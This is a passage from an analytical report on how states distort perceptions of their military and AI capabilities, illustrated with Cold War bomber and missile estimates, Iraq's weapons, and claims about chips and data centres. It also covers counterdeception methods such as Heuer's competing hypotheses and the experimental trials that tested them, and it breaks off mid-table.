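These incentives make statements nearly worthless as evidence when they involve no expense or political risk. If a rival demanded less from any country that announced a powerful new weapon, every country would announce one, whether or not it existed, and the rival would learn to ignore the announcements. Fearon proves this for a simple model of bargaining, though he notes that such statements can matter in some other kinds. A statement is more informative if making it involves expense or political risk, for example because the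 state has to build weapons, mobilise troops or make a public promise that would damage its leaders at home if it proved false.

### When revealing a secret pays

A state with a real advantage has to decide whether to show it. Brendan Green and Austin Long's *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) compares a secret weapon to the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which would destroy all life on earth if the United States attacked the Soviet Union. The machine deters nobody because nobody has heard of it. But revealing a capability can ruin it. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the United States took years to recover even some of that ability.

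Green and Long advise governments that are deciding whether to reveal a capability to consider whether it is unique and how easily the enemy could counter it. They cite Canopy Wing, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command systems. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so the United States had good reason to hide it. But after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States exposed Soviet lies about the incident by revealing that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence radio traffic. This method was not unique, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist the expensive changes needed to defeat it. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019) therefore predicts that states are more likely to reveal a capability that they could replace and that an enemy may be unable to counter.

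A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) gives the example of a navy that reveals how far away it can hit a ship but keeps the missile's technical data secret. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar when they announced their models' cryptographic discoveries without naming the algorithms. They also replaced their own cryptography early, an expensive step that, by Fearon's argument, made their statements easier to believe.

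Appearances can mislead without any false statement. Holmes recounts the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships looked invincible because missiles, guns and antennae crowded their upper decks. American ships looked weaker because they carried their missiles inside the hull, although their technology was far better. Analysts of AI can make the same mistake if they count only what can be photographed. Much of DeepSeek-V3's low training cost came from the model's design, which photographs don't show.

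A state may also reveal a capability in order to make a rival waste money. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) describes how a state can provoke its competitors into spending on defences against something they only partly understand.

### When openness is dangerous

Even a state that is complying with an arms control agreement may refuse inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating, but they may also reveal secrets that would help the other side in a war. As an invented example, suppose an agreement needs inspections with at least a 60% chance of catching a violation, but any inspection with more than a 50% chance would expose too many secrets. No inspection could then meet both requirements. If the safe limit were 70%, inspections with a 60% to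 70% chance would work.

The treaties between the world wars fit this argument. Large warships took years to build, usually in the open, so governments could count each other's ships using spies and newspapers, and they agreed to limits without inspections. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Checking would have required inspectors, and Britain objected, partly because its stocks of war material had in some respects fallen to what the Admiralty called "a dangerously low level". If inspectors had revealed this, France might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

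Britain was therefore hiding weakness. An analyst who assumes that every refusal hides a secret weapon will overestimate states in that position.

Technology can ease the trade-off. In the negotiations that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The two sides agreed to inspections after years of deadlock.

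Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that monitoring may miss a violation but never raises a false alarm. This simplification is reasonable for battleships but less suitable for data centres, where the same chips can do permitted or forbidden work. Closer monitoring there could produce more false accusations as well as more detections.

### Which way to expect a distortion

These arguments lead to rough predictions about how a state will distort what others see.

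| The state's position | Likely distortion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its force is small or unfinished, and it wants to deter others | Overstatement | Soviet bombers in 1955 |
| It has an advantage that a rival could easily cancel | Understatement | American tracking of Soviet submarines |
| It has an advantage that is hard to counter | Display of the effect, with secrecy about the method | American stealth aircraft in the 1980s |
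| It has a weakness that others have not noticed | Silence, which may look like hidden strength | British war stocks in the early 1930s |
| It has something that invites sanctions or attack | Understatement | China's fastest supercomputers |

A state can fit several rows, and its having a motive to lie is not evidence that it has lied. The table is most useful for deciding which error to look for first.

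### The bombers of 1955

In 1955, the Soviet Union showed off its new jet-powered heavy bomber, which Western governments called the Bison, at an air display in Moscow. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history of American estimates, says observers thought they had seen at least 20 because what seem to have been the same ten aircraft flew past in different formations. Some of an air force's planes are always out of service, so 20 in the air implied up to 40 in total. The ten were probably every Bison then in existence. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a specialist blog, also says the Soviets reused aircraft, but describes ten bombers of two types that passed six times.

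In 1954, American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956 they raised the figure to 400 Bisons, the Soviet jet bomber, and added 300 Bears, a propeller-driven heavy bomber. But the Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, calculates that they never fielded more than 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 converted into tankers, compared with the 700 to 800 the agencies had projected.

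The flypast explains only part of the error. In March 1956, analysts put the existing force at about 40 Bisons, the number that the display implied, and expected it to grow tenfold. The same growth from a force of ten would have led to 100, which is close to the true figure. But the analysts wrote that the evidence was fragmentary and that they also relied on judgments of what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They assumed that those leaders would want a large bomber force, whereas the Soviets decided by the late 1950s to concentrate on missiles.

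The agencies also overestimated the Bear, expecting three times too many, even though the CIA's history mentions only three of them at a show in July 1955 and describes no trick. The flypast probably made the error worse, but much of it came from what analysts already believed.

By May 1957 US agencies took possible deception seriously enough to devote a special estimate to it, *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957). Photographs from U-2 spy planes and a detailed study of Soviet aircraft factories corrected the estimates of Soviet bomber numbers, and the "bomber gap" had disappeared by 1958. The factories were better evidence than a parade because their capacity limited how many bombers the Soviets could build, while a parade showed only what the Soviets chose to display.

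The bluff also worked against the Soviets. Arms Control Wonk notes that the campaign to build more American bombers intensified after the 1955 show. Overstatement works best against a rival that backs down, but the United States could afford to build more bombers.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. Until then, American agencies had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Garthoff describes their reaction to the two launches as somewhat panicked.

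| Source | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|
| US estimate, December 1957 | Up to 500 |
| A later US estimate | 140 to 200 |
| US estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| US Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 launchers |
| Actual number, according to Garthoff | 4 |

The middle estimate in the *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, was a forecast for mid-year. All the agencies then thought a force of more than 200 was unlikely. A later estimate published by the same office confirms that the Soviets deployed their bulky first ICBM on only four launchers, all at one complex.

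Soviet leaders encouraged the error. The September estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), said Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". Horelick and Rush (1965), in *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy*, treat this as an attempt to gain political advantage from weapons the Soviets did not yet have in large numbers. But the September estimate also counted 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, mostly within reach of Europe, so Soviet claims of great striking power were much closer to the truth for Europe than for the United States.

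The evidence did not settle the matter until satellites photographed the likely deployment areas in 1961. For example, the Soviets stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959. The Air Force thought this meant the missile worked and was being deployed. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought it meant the missile had problems, and they were right. But a pause in testing was likely in either case, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1.

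Caution also pushed the figures up. Garthoff writes that analysts thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance. Planning this way can be sensible. If each missile too few in the estimate does nine times as much harm as each missile too many, the best planning figure is one with a 90% chance of being at least as high as the true number. But it is a mistake to present that figure as the most likely one. Such caution helps a bluffer, because a weak hint of strength can raise the worst case a great deal even if it hardly changes the best guess.

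The Air Force consistently gave the highest estimates and had the most to gain from them, because it would operate many of the bombers and missiles that the United States bought in response. Its analysts may have been sincere, but a reader who saw only their figures would have been misled by the Air Force as well as by Soviet propaganda.

After analysts discovered the exaggeration, they may have overcorrected. In September 1961 most agencies expected 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, while the Air Force expected about 250. Garthoff writes that the Soviet force levelled off at 209 between 1963 and 1965. The Air Force may have been closer this time, depending on when the Soviet force reached that level.

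Soviet leaders did not exaggerate everything. Mihalka, in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981*, proposes comparing Soviet claims with the forces actually deployed, and the comparison does not always show exaggeration. In January 1960 Nikita Khrushchev announced that he would cut the armed forces by a third from 3,624,000. The American estimate at the time was 4,325,000, and Garthoff lists Soviet manpower in the late 1950s among the agencies' substantial overestimates. Khrushchev would have had reason to inflate the starting figure to make his cut look more generous, so a number below his rivals' estimate deserved to be taken seriously.

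### Saddam Hussein's missing weapons

After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it had obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed that the weapons were gone, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

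Post-war investigations explained the obstruction as a bluff, meant to make Iran and Saddam Hussein's enemies inside Iraq think he might still have the weapons. Such a bluff is hard to direct at one audience, because any doubt that deterred Iran would also alarm the United States.

Coe and Vaynman, who draw on work by Gregory Koblentz, think the investigators misread Saddam. The United States was secretly helping his opponents to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors needed to see his palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons, but he also lived there. The security office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes also protected him. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss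 whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

This is good evidence that he feared for his safety, because a bluff aimed at Iran could have used any well-guarded building and would not explain those private conversations. He could also have wanted to deter Iran, and this evidence does not suggest otherwise.

The pattern would have been much less useful before the war. The same office hid weapons and guarded the president, so an Iraq that still had weapons would have obstructed inspectors at many of the same places. The recordings distinguish between the explanations better, but the United States captured them too late to use them before the war.

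Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. That is less certain. By their own account, the US government was trying to remove Saddam, so it might not have been satisfied with his disarmament.

### Claims about computing and chips

Green and Long's theory largely fits China's treatment of its best supercomputers. It predicts concealment, because the United States could respond to a newly revealed machine by restricting exports to its operator, and Chinese centres did stop submitting their fastest machines to the TOP500 list. The theory explains less well why one of them submitted LineShine in 2026. Perhaps officials wanted the prestige and thought that a machine without specialised AI chips would reveal little.

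A government that hopes to attract investment, or to make export controls look futile, has the opposite incentive. It can report an impressive national total without inventing a single chip, because announced capacity shrinks at each step towards actual use:

Computing in use = announced capacity × share built × share of that equipped and powered × share of that in use

Suppose a government announces 100,000 H100-equivalents. If developers have built 60% of the sites, and 70% of that capacity has chips and electricity, 42,000 H100-equivalents are ready to run. Customers might use only half of those, or 21,000. A covert project or an emergency programme could quickly take over the idle chips, so an analyst worried about either should count all 42,000.

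A country can also inflate its total through its choice of unit. Nvidia's H800 chip has a peak rate twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a country could double the reported computing power of its H800s by giving the 8-bit figure instead of the 16-bit one. A total that does not specify the type of arithmetic is of little use for comparing countries.

Outside evidence has counted against some claims about AI hardware, including Khazna's early report of finished steelwork in Ajman and Jensen Huang's remark that Nvidia's largest systems were too big to smuggle. The Shenzhen prototype casts doubt on ASML's forecast that China was many years from matching its lithography, but the forecast could still prove right because a prototype is far from a production machine.

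Estimates of Huawei's chip output require particular care, because people outside China also gain from making the company look strong or weak. Nvidia wants to sell to Chinese customers, and it can argue that export controls hand the market to a competitor if Huawei looks strong. Officials who defend the controls would prefer Huawei to look weak, because that suggests the controls are working. Officials who want tighter controls, or more money for American AI, may prefer it to look strong. Huawei wants customers to believe that it can deliver, but it does not want to provoke new restrictions.

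A figure is therefore more credible when it hurts the speaker's own case, as it would if Nvidia said that Huawei could make few chips, or if a defender of export controls said that it could make many. Estimates based on physical limits, such as Epoch AI's calculation from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, depend less on anyone's motives. They can still be wrong if some supply is hidden, as happened with the TSMC dies in Huawei's processors.

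Bluffing about AI could be more dangerous than bluffing about bombers. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and concludes that the risk of a pre-emptive attack is significant. If a state exaggerated its progress to impress investors, it could convince a rival that the rival had little time left to act. Honest reporting would not remove the danger, however. The essay puts more weight on another of Fearon's causes of war, which is that rivals cannot make promises they trust each other to keep.

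### Planted evidence

States usually exaggerate in their own name, but they plant false material so that it appears to come from someone else. The United States allegedly planted such material to protect its stealth aircraft. Green and Long recount that in the early 1980s French intelligence obtained the "Farewell Dossier", which revealed most of what the KGB was trying to learn about Western technology. The United States could then tailor false information to Soviet interests. One of the CIA officers behind the campaign later wrote that the Pentagon had introduced misleading details about stealth aircraft, other aircraft and space defence.

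In 1988 the CIA concluded that the Soviets knew enough about stealth to anticipate the threat, but it had no evidence that they had a system to defeat it. Green and Long see this as a successful partial revelation. They may be right, but stealth was hard to counter, so the Soviets might have lacked such a system even if every detail they stole had been true.

Generative AI makes planted material easier to produce. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer now at the RAND Corporation, warns that a dishonest informant can use a language model to write plausible reports. Convincing false photographs, videos and documents used to require help from an intelligence agency, but now anyone can make them. Methods for detecting such fakes and for evading detection are both improving. Mulligan argues that such deception is now possible but does not describe actual cases.

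Mulligan is concerned with secret informants, but a forger could give the same material to a journalist as a leaked memo or purchase order. An internal document about a training run would be especially tempting to forge, because so little reliable information exists to compare it with. Forging trade records would be riskier, because a real shipment leaves matching entries with the seller, the carrier and customs.

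A synthetic satellite image could show a data centre that does not exist or an empty field where one stands. It would be most effective on social media, where people may share a picture without asking which satellite took it. Analysts who buy images directly from several companies would be harder to fool, because the forger would have to corrupt all the companies' archives. The fake would also have to fit earlier pictures of the site, including those taken during the months of construction.

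Text written in bulk can hide real information among distractions even if nobody believes it, a tactic Whaley calls dazzling. Suppose there are 200 genuine web pages about a chip factory and someone adds 1,800 false ones. Only 10% of the pages are then genuine. If a filter removes 95% of the false pages and keeps 90% of the genuine ones, 90 false and 180 genuine pages remain. A third of what the analyst reads is still false, and the filter has discarded 20 genuine pages, which could include the most important one.

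Bulk text is a particular threat to methods that rely on counting. A thousand false job adverts could make a laboratory seem to be expanding rapidly, even if each would look suspicious to a reader. Counting independent sources is safer than counting pages, because many pages may repeat the same false claim.

Fake accounts can make an invented story appear to have independent support. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts linked to China that were producing material against American data centres. *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes comments and images that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills and warned of blackouts. OpenAI believes that a Chinese technology company working for provincial governments ran the operation.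 In a similar campaign in 2022, Chinese accounts posed as Texans to encourage opposition to rare-earth processing plants in Texas and Oklahoma.

This was an attempt to influence public opinion, and it is not evidence that China faked data about anyone's AI capabilities. If it succeeded, the United States might build fewer data centres, but outsiders could still count the existing ones just as accurately.

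The operation also does not show that opposition to data centres is mainly foreign. Residents in places such as Tucson had their own reasons to object, including the developers' secrecy. FDD acknowledges that the subject divides Americans and that politicians in both parties want limits. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Brett Guthrie have nevertheless asked the government to investigate Chinese involvement. OpenAI is well placed to detect such an operation because it can see how people use its accounts, but it also needs data centres and benefits if opponents of data centres look like foreign agents.

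## How analysts test for deception

Outside analysts seldom see who is behind a deception, as OpenAI could when it found the false accounts on its own service. They have to work out from the papers, photographs and records themselves whether someone planted or arranged them. Methods of noticing deception and correcting an estimate for it are called counterdeception.

### Heuer's competing hypotheses

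The best-known method comes from Richards Heuer, who was a CIA operations officer for 24 years. According to the CIA's *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, one of his last assignments was to research and teach the deception practices of opposing intelligence services. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, collected articles he had written for CIA colleagues between 1978 and 1986. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* observes that most analysts pick the explanation that seems likeliest and then look for evidence to support it. They usually find plenty, but much of it would support other explanations just as well. Heuer's alternative, often shortened to ACH, has eight steps:

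1. List the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who think differently.
2. List the evidence for and against each one, including evidence that ought to exist but is missing.
3. Put the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and compare each item with every explanation.
4. Reword the explanations if necessary, and remove evidence that fits all of them equally well.
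5. Try to disprove each explanation. The one with the least evidence against it is provisionally the likeliest.
6. Ask how the conclusion would change if the few most important items were wrong or faked.
7. Report how likely every explanation is, not only the favourite.
8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion was wrong.

The table below applies the third step to an invented data centre. The last column shows how easily someone could fake each item, as Heuer suggests noting.

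| Evidence | Commercial site | Covert project without a cover | Covert project with a cover | Easy to fake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian papers and named customers | Fits | Does not fit | Fits | Yes |
| Enough power for 10,000 chips | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
| Customers' own accounts show that they rent only a third of the capacity | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits | No |

The analyst can remove the row about power, because all three explanations predict the evidence in it. She should spend most of her time on the customers' accounts, which are hard to fake and are evidence against the explanation that this is an ordinary business.

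The table also shows a weakness of the method. No evidence in it counts against a covert project with a cover, and none could if the analyst assumes that the cover is perfect. An analyst who ranks explanations by how little evidence contradicts them would then put a hidden project first, or equal first, at almost any data centre.

Heuer was more worried about the opposite mistake of dropping an explanation too early, and he uses deception as his example. A well-run deception leaves few signs, so he argues that analysts should keep the possibility open until they have disproved it or at least searched systematically and found nothing. He repeats the advice in the book's closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*.

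### The deception checklists

Four checklists help analysts decide how seriously to take possible deception. The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* credits them to Randy Pherson, a former intelligence analyst. But Heuer had already told analysts to consider a foreign planner's motive, opportunity and means. The right-hand column applies the checklists to the Soviet officials who received British and American visitors at Biopreparat in 1991.

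| Checklist | What the analyst asks | Biopreparat in 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Motive, opportunity and means | Would they gain by deceiving us, and could they do it? | They were breaking a treaty and controlled the buildings |
| Past opposition practices | Have they done this before? | Their government had blamed contaminated meat for the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths |
| Manipulability of sources | Could they control what our source sees or reports? | They could clean the laboratories before the visitors arrived |
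| Evaluation of evidence | Is the evidence credible in itself, and do independent sources support it? | The safety barriers were too elaborate for the research they described |

The first three checklists show how easy deception would be, not whether it has happened. Many honest organisations would do badly on them. An AI company, for example, has a reason to look advanced, writes its own announcements and may have exaggerated before. Only the last checklist examines the evidence itself. IrregularChat Wiki's *Deception Detection* divides that checklist into credibility and corroboration.

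The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) advises analysts to judge a source and its information separately, because an excellent source may pass on a third-hand rumour and a source with a poor record may occasionally be right. For open sources, the primer also advises analysts to check who translated the text and what its author was trying to achieve.

### Adding deception to the calculation

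Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, warned that Heuer's method could make analysts easier to deceive. Both worked at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that advises the US government. In their view, the method encourages analysts to ask how likely an explanation is given the evidence, but not how often the same evidence appears when the explanation is false. A concealer can exploit this by faking a sign that people associate with an activity.

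In their example, an analyst detects krypton gas in a country and concludes that it is enriching uranium. (Radioactive krypton is a sign of reprocessing spent nuclear fuel, but the reasoning is the same.) But engineers also use krypton to find leaks in pipelines. If analysts would detect the gas in 90% of countries with a secret nuclear programme and 60% of those without one (figures invented for this report), the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. A country could also release krypton on purpose to make its neighbours think it had a weapons programme.

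Stech and Elsässer modified the method so that analysts include deception among the explanations from the start and estimate two probabilities for every item of evidence: the chance of seeing it if an explanation is true and the chance if it is false. A computer then combines the estimates and identifies the evidence that would change the conclusion most. Analysts can use this to see what to look for next and what a concealer would most need to hide.

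Stech and Elsässer illustrated the method with the Battle of Midway in June 1942. Japan planned to seize the island and expected to surprise the American fleet, but American codebreakers had worked out most of the plan, and false radio traffic made it seem that the US aircraft carriers were still in the south-west Pacific. Stech and Elsässer's analysis started with a 9% probability of an American ambush and then added the evidence that Japan had at the time. The probability rose to 70% in May and 98% by 3 June.

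Those figures imply that the evidence was about 500 times more likely if an ambush was coming than if it was not. But Stech and Elsässer chose the probabilities themselves, 62 years later and knowing who had won. When they only counted the items of evidence for and against each explanation, the two were nearly level. Ten items supported an ambush and seven went against it, while nine supported the Japanese plan's main assumption and nine went against it. The example shows how the method works, but it is weak evidence that Japanese analysts could have reached the same answer before the battle.

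Some of the most useful evidence was the absence of sightings. The radio traffic placed the carriers in the south-west Pacific, but Japanese forces did not see them there after 17 May. McNaught (2011), in *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework*, also found that this kind of calculation performs better when it includes what analysts failed to observe.

### What a cover does to a likelihood ratio

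The same calculation shows how much an analyst can learn from evidence that a concealer may have faked. A hypothetical site publishes civilian papers and has civilian customers. The probability of these signs is 0.9 if the site is civilian and 0.2 if it is a covert project that made no effort to disguise itself, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a civilian site is 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5.

Now suppose that a covert project has a 70% chance of maintaining a cover, and that a project with a cover shows the signs just as often as a real civilian site. The probability of seeing them at a covert site is then:

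0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

The likelihood ratio drops to 0.9 ÷ 0.69, or about 1.3. If the analyst initially gave the site a 10% chance of being covert, the papers and customers would lower that to about 2% by the first calculation but only to about 8% by the second. She should therefore give very little weight to evidence under the concealer's control.

Evidence that is harder to fake deserves more weight. If a covert project had only a 10% chance of faking the same signs, the ratio would be 3.3. An analyst therefore needs to estimate how hard and expensive each sign would be to fake, and how strongly it points to civilian work.

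Even when covers are common, a lack of civilian signs, such as customers, is still informative. A civilian site would lack them with a probability of 0.1 and a covert one with a probability of 0.31, so their absence gives a likelihood ratio of about 3 in favour of a covert project. An effective cover can still hide a project, but a site that should have customers and has none deserves a closer look.

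### Looking for things that do not fit

R. V. Jones, a physicist who directed British scientific intelligence during the Second World War, and Barton Whaley both tested for deception by looking for incongruities. A fake has to resemble the real thing in the ways the observer checks, but it seldom matches in every way. Whaley and a colleague, Busby, concentrated on choosing collection methods likely to reveal these mismatches.

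Stech and Elsässer summarise Jones as recommending that analysts examine an oddity through several independent channels and at both finer and coarser levels of detail. He also advised comparing how much the data vary, since a forger may get the average right but the variation wrong. For example, a laboratory that published exactly one paper every month for a year would have an unremarkable total of 12. But if papers appeared at random at an average of one a month, the chance of exactly one in each month would be e⁻¹², or about six in a million. Such regularity might mean that someone is filling a quota to maintain a cover, or that the laboratory has a monthly newsletter, so the analyst would need to check how similar laboratories publish.

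Jones's third recommendation was to provoke a revealing response. American codebreakers did this before the Battle of Midway, when they suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway. The garrison there announced over unencrypted radio that it was short of fresh water, and Japanese messages soon reported that AF was short of water. Similarly, someone who doubts that a data centre is commercial could ask to rent capacity there. An offer would be modest evidence that the business is real, but a refusal would be harder to interpret because many commercial data centres are full.

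Most oddities in the evidence have nothing to do with deception. Stech and Elsässer give the example of a satellite image obscured by fog, which looks much like one obscured by a deliberate smokescreen. They call isolated failures "local" and a coordinated effort "global", and expect only the latter to distort many kinds of evidence in the same direction. One out-of-date job advert at an AI company is probably an accident. If the adverts, papers and customs records all pointed to the same false number of chips, an accident would be a poor explanation. But true records also match, so agreement between sources can help rule out random error but not deception.

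### Does the method improve judgement?

American and British intelligence agencies widely teach Heuer's method, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), but researchers have tested it very little. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) noted that most experiments on confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) used abstract puzzles with only a few items of evidence. Their own experiment, published in a journal in 2008, used a more realistic task but had only 24 participants in four groups. ACH reduced the bias among non-analysts and had no effect on analysts, but with about six people in each group, neither result is reliable.

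A later trial randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use ACH or to work in their own way. They judged which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to, using the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. The ACH group's probabilities were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 100%, with a total of 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other.

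The analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising which facts were informative, but this did not make their final answers more accurate.

Dhami (2019) examined how the same analysts had worked. Most of the ACH group departed from the method by counting evidence for each tribe as well as evidence against it, and 80% of the other group drew up a similar table without being told to. The trial therefore partly compared two groups using tables, which would make any benefit of the table itself hard to detect.

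Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 227 Canadian graduates, who judged whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Earlier trials had used precise percentages, which critics could object were unlike real intelligence, so this evidence included vague words such as "likely" and informants of varying reliability. The ACH group's judgements were no more consistent than the control group's. Karvetski and Mandel also cite a 2019 study by Whitesmith in which ACH did not reduce confirmation bias.

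Heuer's defenders have traditionally replied that a structured method may be imperfect but almost certainly does no harm, which is harder to maintain after the British trial. Another defence, in a reader's comment on the annotation site Hypothesis, suggests that trials find no benefit because Heuer's teaching has already reduced bias among analysts. This fits a test of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, in which about two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides and only a fifth relied on supporting evidence alone. But they took the test before any training in ACH, so they must have learned to do this in some other way.

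Another defence of the method is that it records an analyst's reasoning, so colleagues can find mistakes later. These trials did not test that benefit. They also provide little evidence about deception, because none of them had an opponent who chose what the participants would see. The British participants were even told to assume the detained man had taken a truth serum.

The results support using Heuer's table as a checklist and a record, but not to calculate the answer. In the British trial, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging all 50 sets of answers worked better, reducing the error by 61%. This method would not protect a group whose members had all seen the same faked evidence.

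### Comparing records from different hands

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not secretly using nuclear material for weapons. It has an advantage over most outside analysts because governments have to declare their nuclear material and facilities, and its inspectors can visit and take samples. The agency compares the declarations and inspection findings with open sources, including scientific papers, trade information and commercial satellite images. If it finds a contradiction, it can ask the government about that specific point.

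In 2004, for example, the IAEA found open publications by current and former staff of Egypt's atomic energy authority that described uranium work Egypt had not declared. The agency asked Egypt about the work and sent inspectors, and Egypt acknowledged that it had failed to report some experiments and facilities. In 2005 the IAEA said that what inspectors had seen so far was consistent with Egypt's explanation. The publications alone could not have shown whether the omissions were part of a weapons programme.

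AI companies and governments make no comparable declarations about their computing, so analysts compare whatever separate records exist. The most convincing comparisons use records from people with different interests, such as the borrower's and manufacturer's records used to identify the Nvidia rack in Shanghai. The arithmetic that supports DeepSeek's reported training hours relies partly on DeepSeek's own figures, so it is a good test for careless mistakes but a weaker one for deception, because someone who invents one figure can adjust the others to fit.

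An analyst can count her independent sources by tracing each claim to the person who first recorded it and asking whether the concealer could have influenced that person.

### When suspicion becomes the mistake

In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, Heuer (1981) warned that an analyst can explain almost any evidence as part of a deception. He wrote that once someone assumes deception, the idea is "almost immune to disconfirmation". He cited the CIA's handling of Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected in 1964. The agency suspected that Moscow had sent him to mislead it, and imprisoned him for more than three years. It eventually accepted that he was genuine.

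Heuer also cites Whaley's research on surprise attacks, which included ten cases where an enemy obtained detailed military plans beforehand. Five sets of plans were fake, and the enemy believed all of them. The other five were real, but the enemy dismissed four as fakes. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that suspicion helps only if it enables analysts to tell real evidence from false.

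Greater alertness to deception can even make an analyst's judgment worse. If she distrusts all the evidence, she has to rely more on her existing beliefs, and she will be most inclined to reject whatever contradicts them. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence thought Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was probably a trick to hide preparations for an attack. Sadat visited that month, and the two countries signed a peace treaty in 1979.

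The most damaging recent example is the US intelligence estimate of October 2002, which stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had hidden such weapons before, so analysts had good reason to consider deception. But they treated the lack of evidence as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding the weapons. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that analysts had too readily accepted evidence for the weapons and explained away evidence against them.

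An Iraqi informant code-named Curveball, one of the American analysts' main sources, claimed that Iraq made biological agents in mobile laboratories. This appeared to explain why no biological weapons factory had been found, since laboratories that could move were consistent with every empty building. He had invented the story. German intelligence controlled access to him, so the American analysts worked mainly from reports of his interviews. Karvetski and Mandel cite the affair as an example of what can happen when analysts misjudge a source.

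The Defense Intelligence Agency's primer later used "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" as an example of a badly framed question. Analysts who ask it are assuming that the weapons exist, so they can only take a failed search to mean that nobody has looked in the right place.

An empty search can't make hidden weapons more likely, because it is at least as probable when there is nothing to find. Suppose a search has a 95% chance of missing a well-hidden programme and always finds nothing if there is no programme. Each empty search then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 in favour of the programme, which is slight evidence against it. An analyst who began 90% sure would be only 41% sure after 50 independent searches. (Real searches are not fully independent, since someone who learns of the inspectors' plans in advance could defeat many of them in the same way.)

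Missing evidence can point towards a secret programme only when innocent activity would have produced that evidence, as with the fission papers whose absence Flyorov noticed. Iraq's missing records were a weaker case. Iraq said it had destroyed its weapons in 1991 but could not document all of the destruction. Complete records would have helped its case, but a government that had destroyed weapons secretly and in haste might well have kept poor records.

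### Making suspicion testable

Heuer's two warnings are in tension. If analysts keep deception in mind until they disprove it, and nothing can disprove it, they will always suspect it. They can avoid this by writing down beforehand which results would make deception less likely, and by how much.

Probability theory provides a simple check on whether a suspicion is testable:

Probability now = chance of result A × probability after A + chance of result B × probability after B

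Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a site is covert. She says that finding customers would raise this to 30%, because it would show that the site has a careful cover, and that finding none would raise it to 40%. Her reasoning is inconsistent, because her current estimate should be an average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, and no such average of 30% and 40% can equal 20%. If one result would raise her estimate, the other must lower it.

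She could instead choose three tests that use records the operator does not control and estimate each result before looking. The probabilities here are invented.

| Test | Chance of passing if commercial | Chance of passing if covert |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' own accounts match the capacity the operator says it rents out | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Former employees' profiles include the sales and support staff a cloud company needs | 0.9 | 0.6 |
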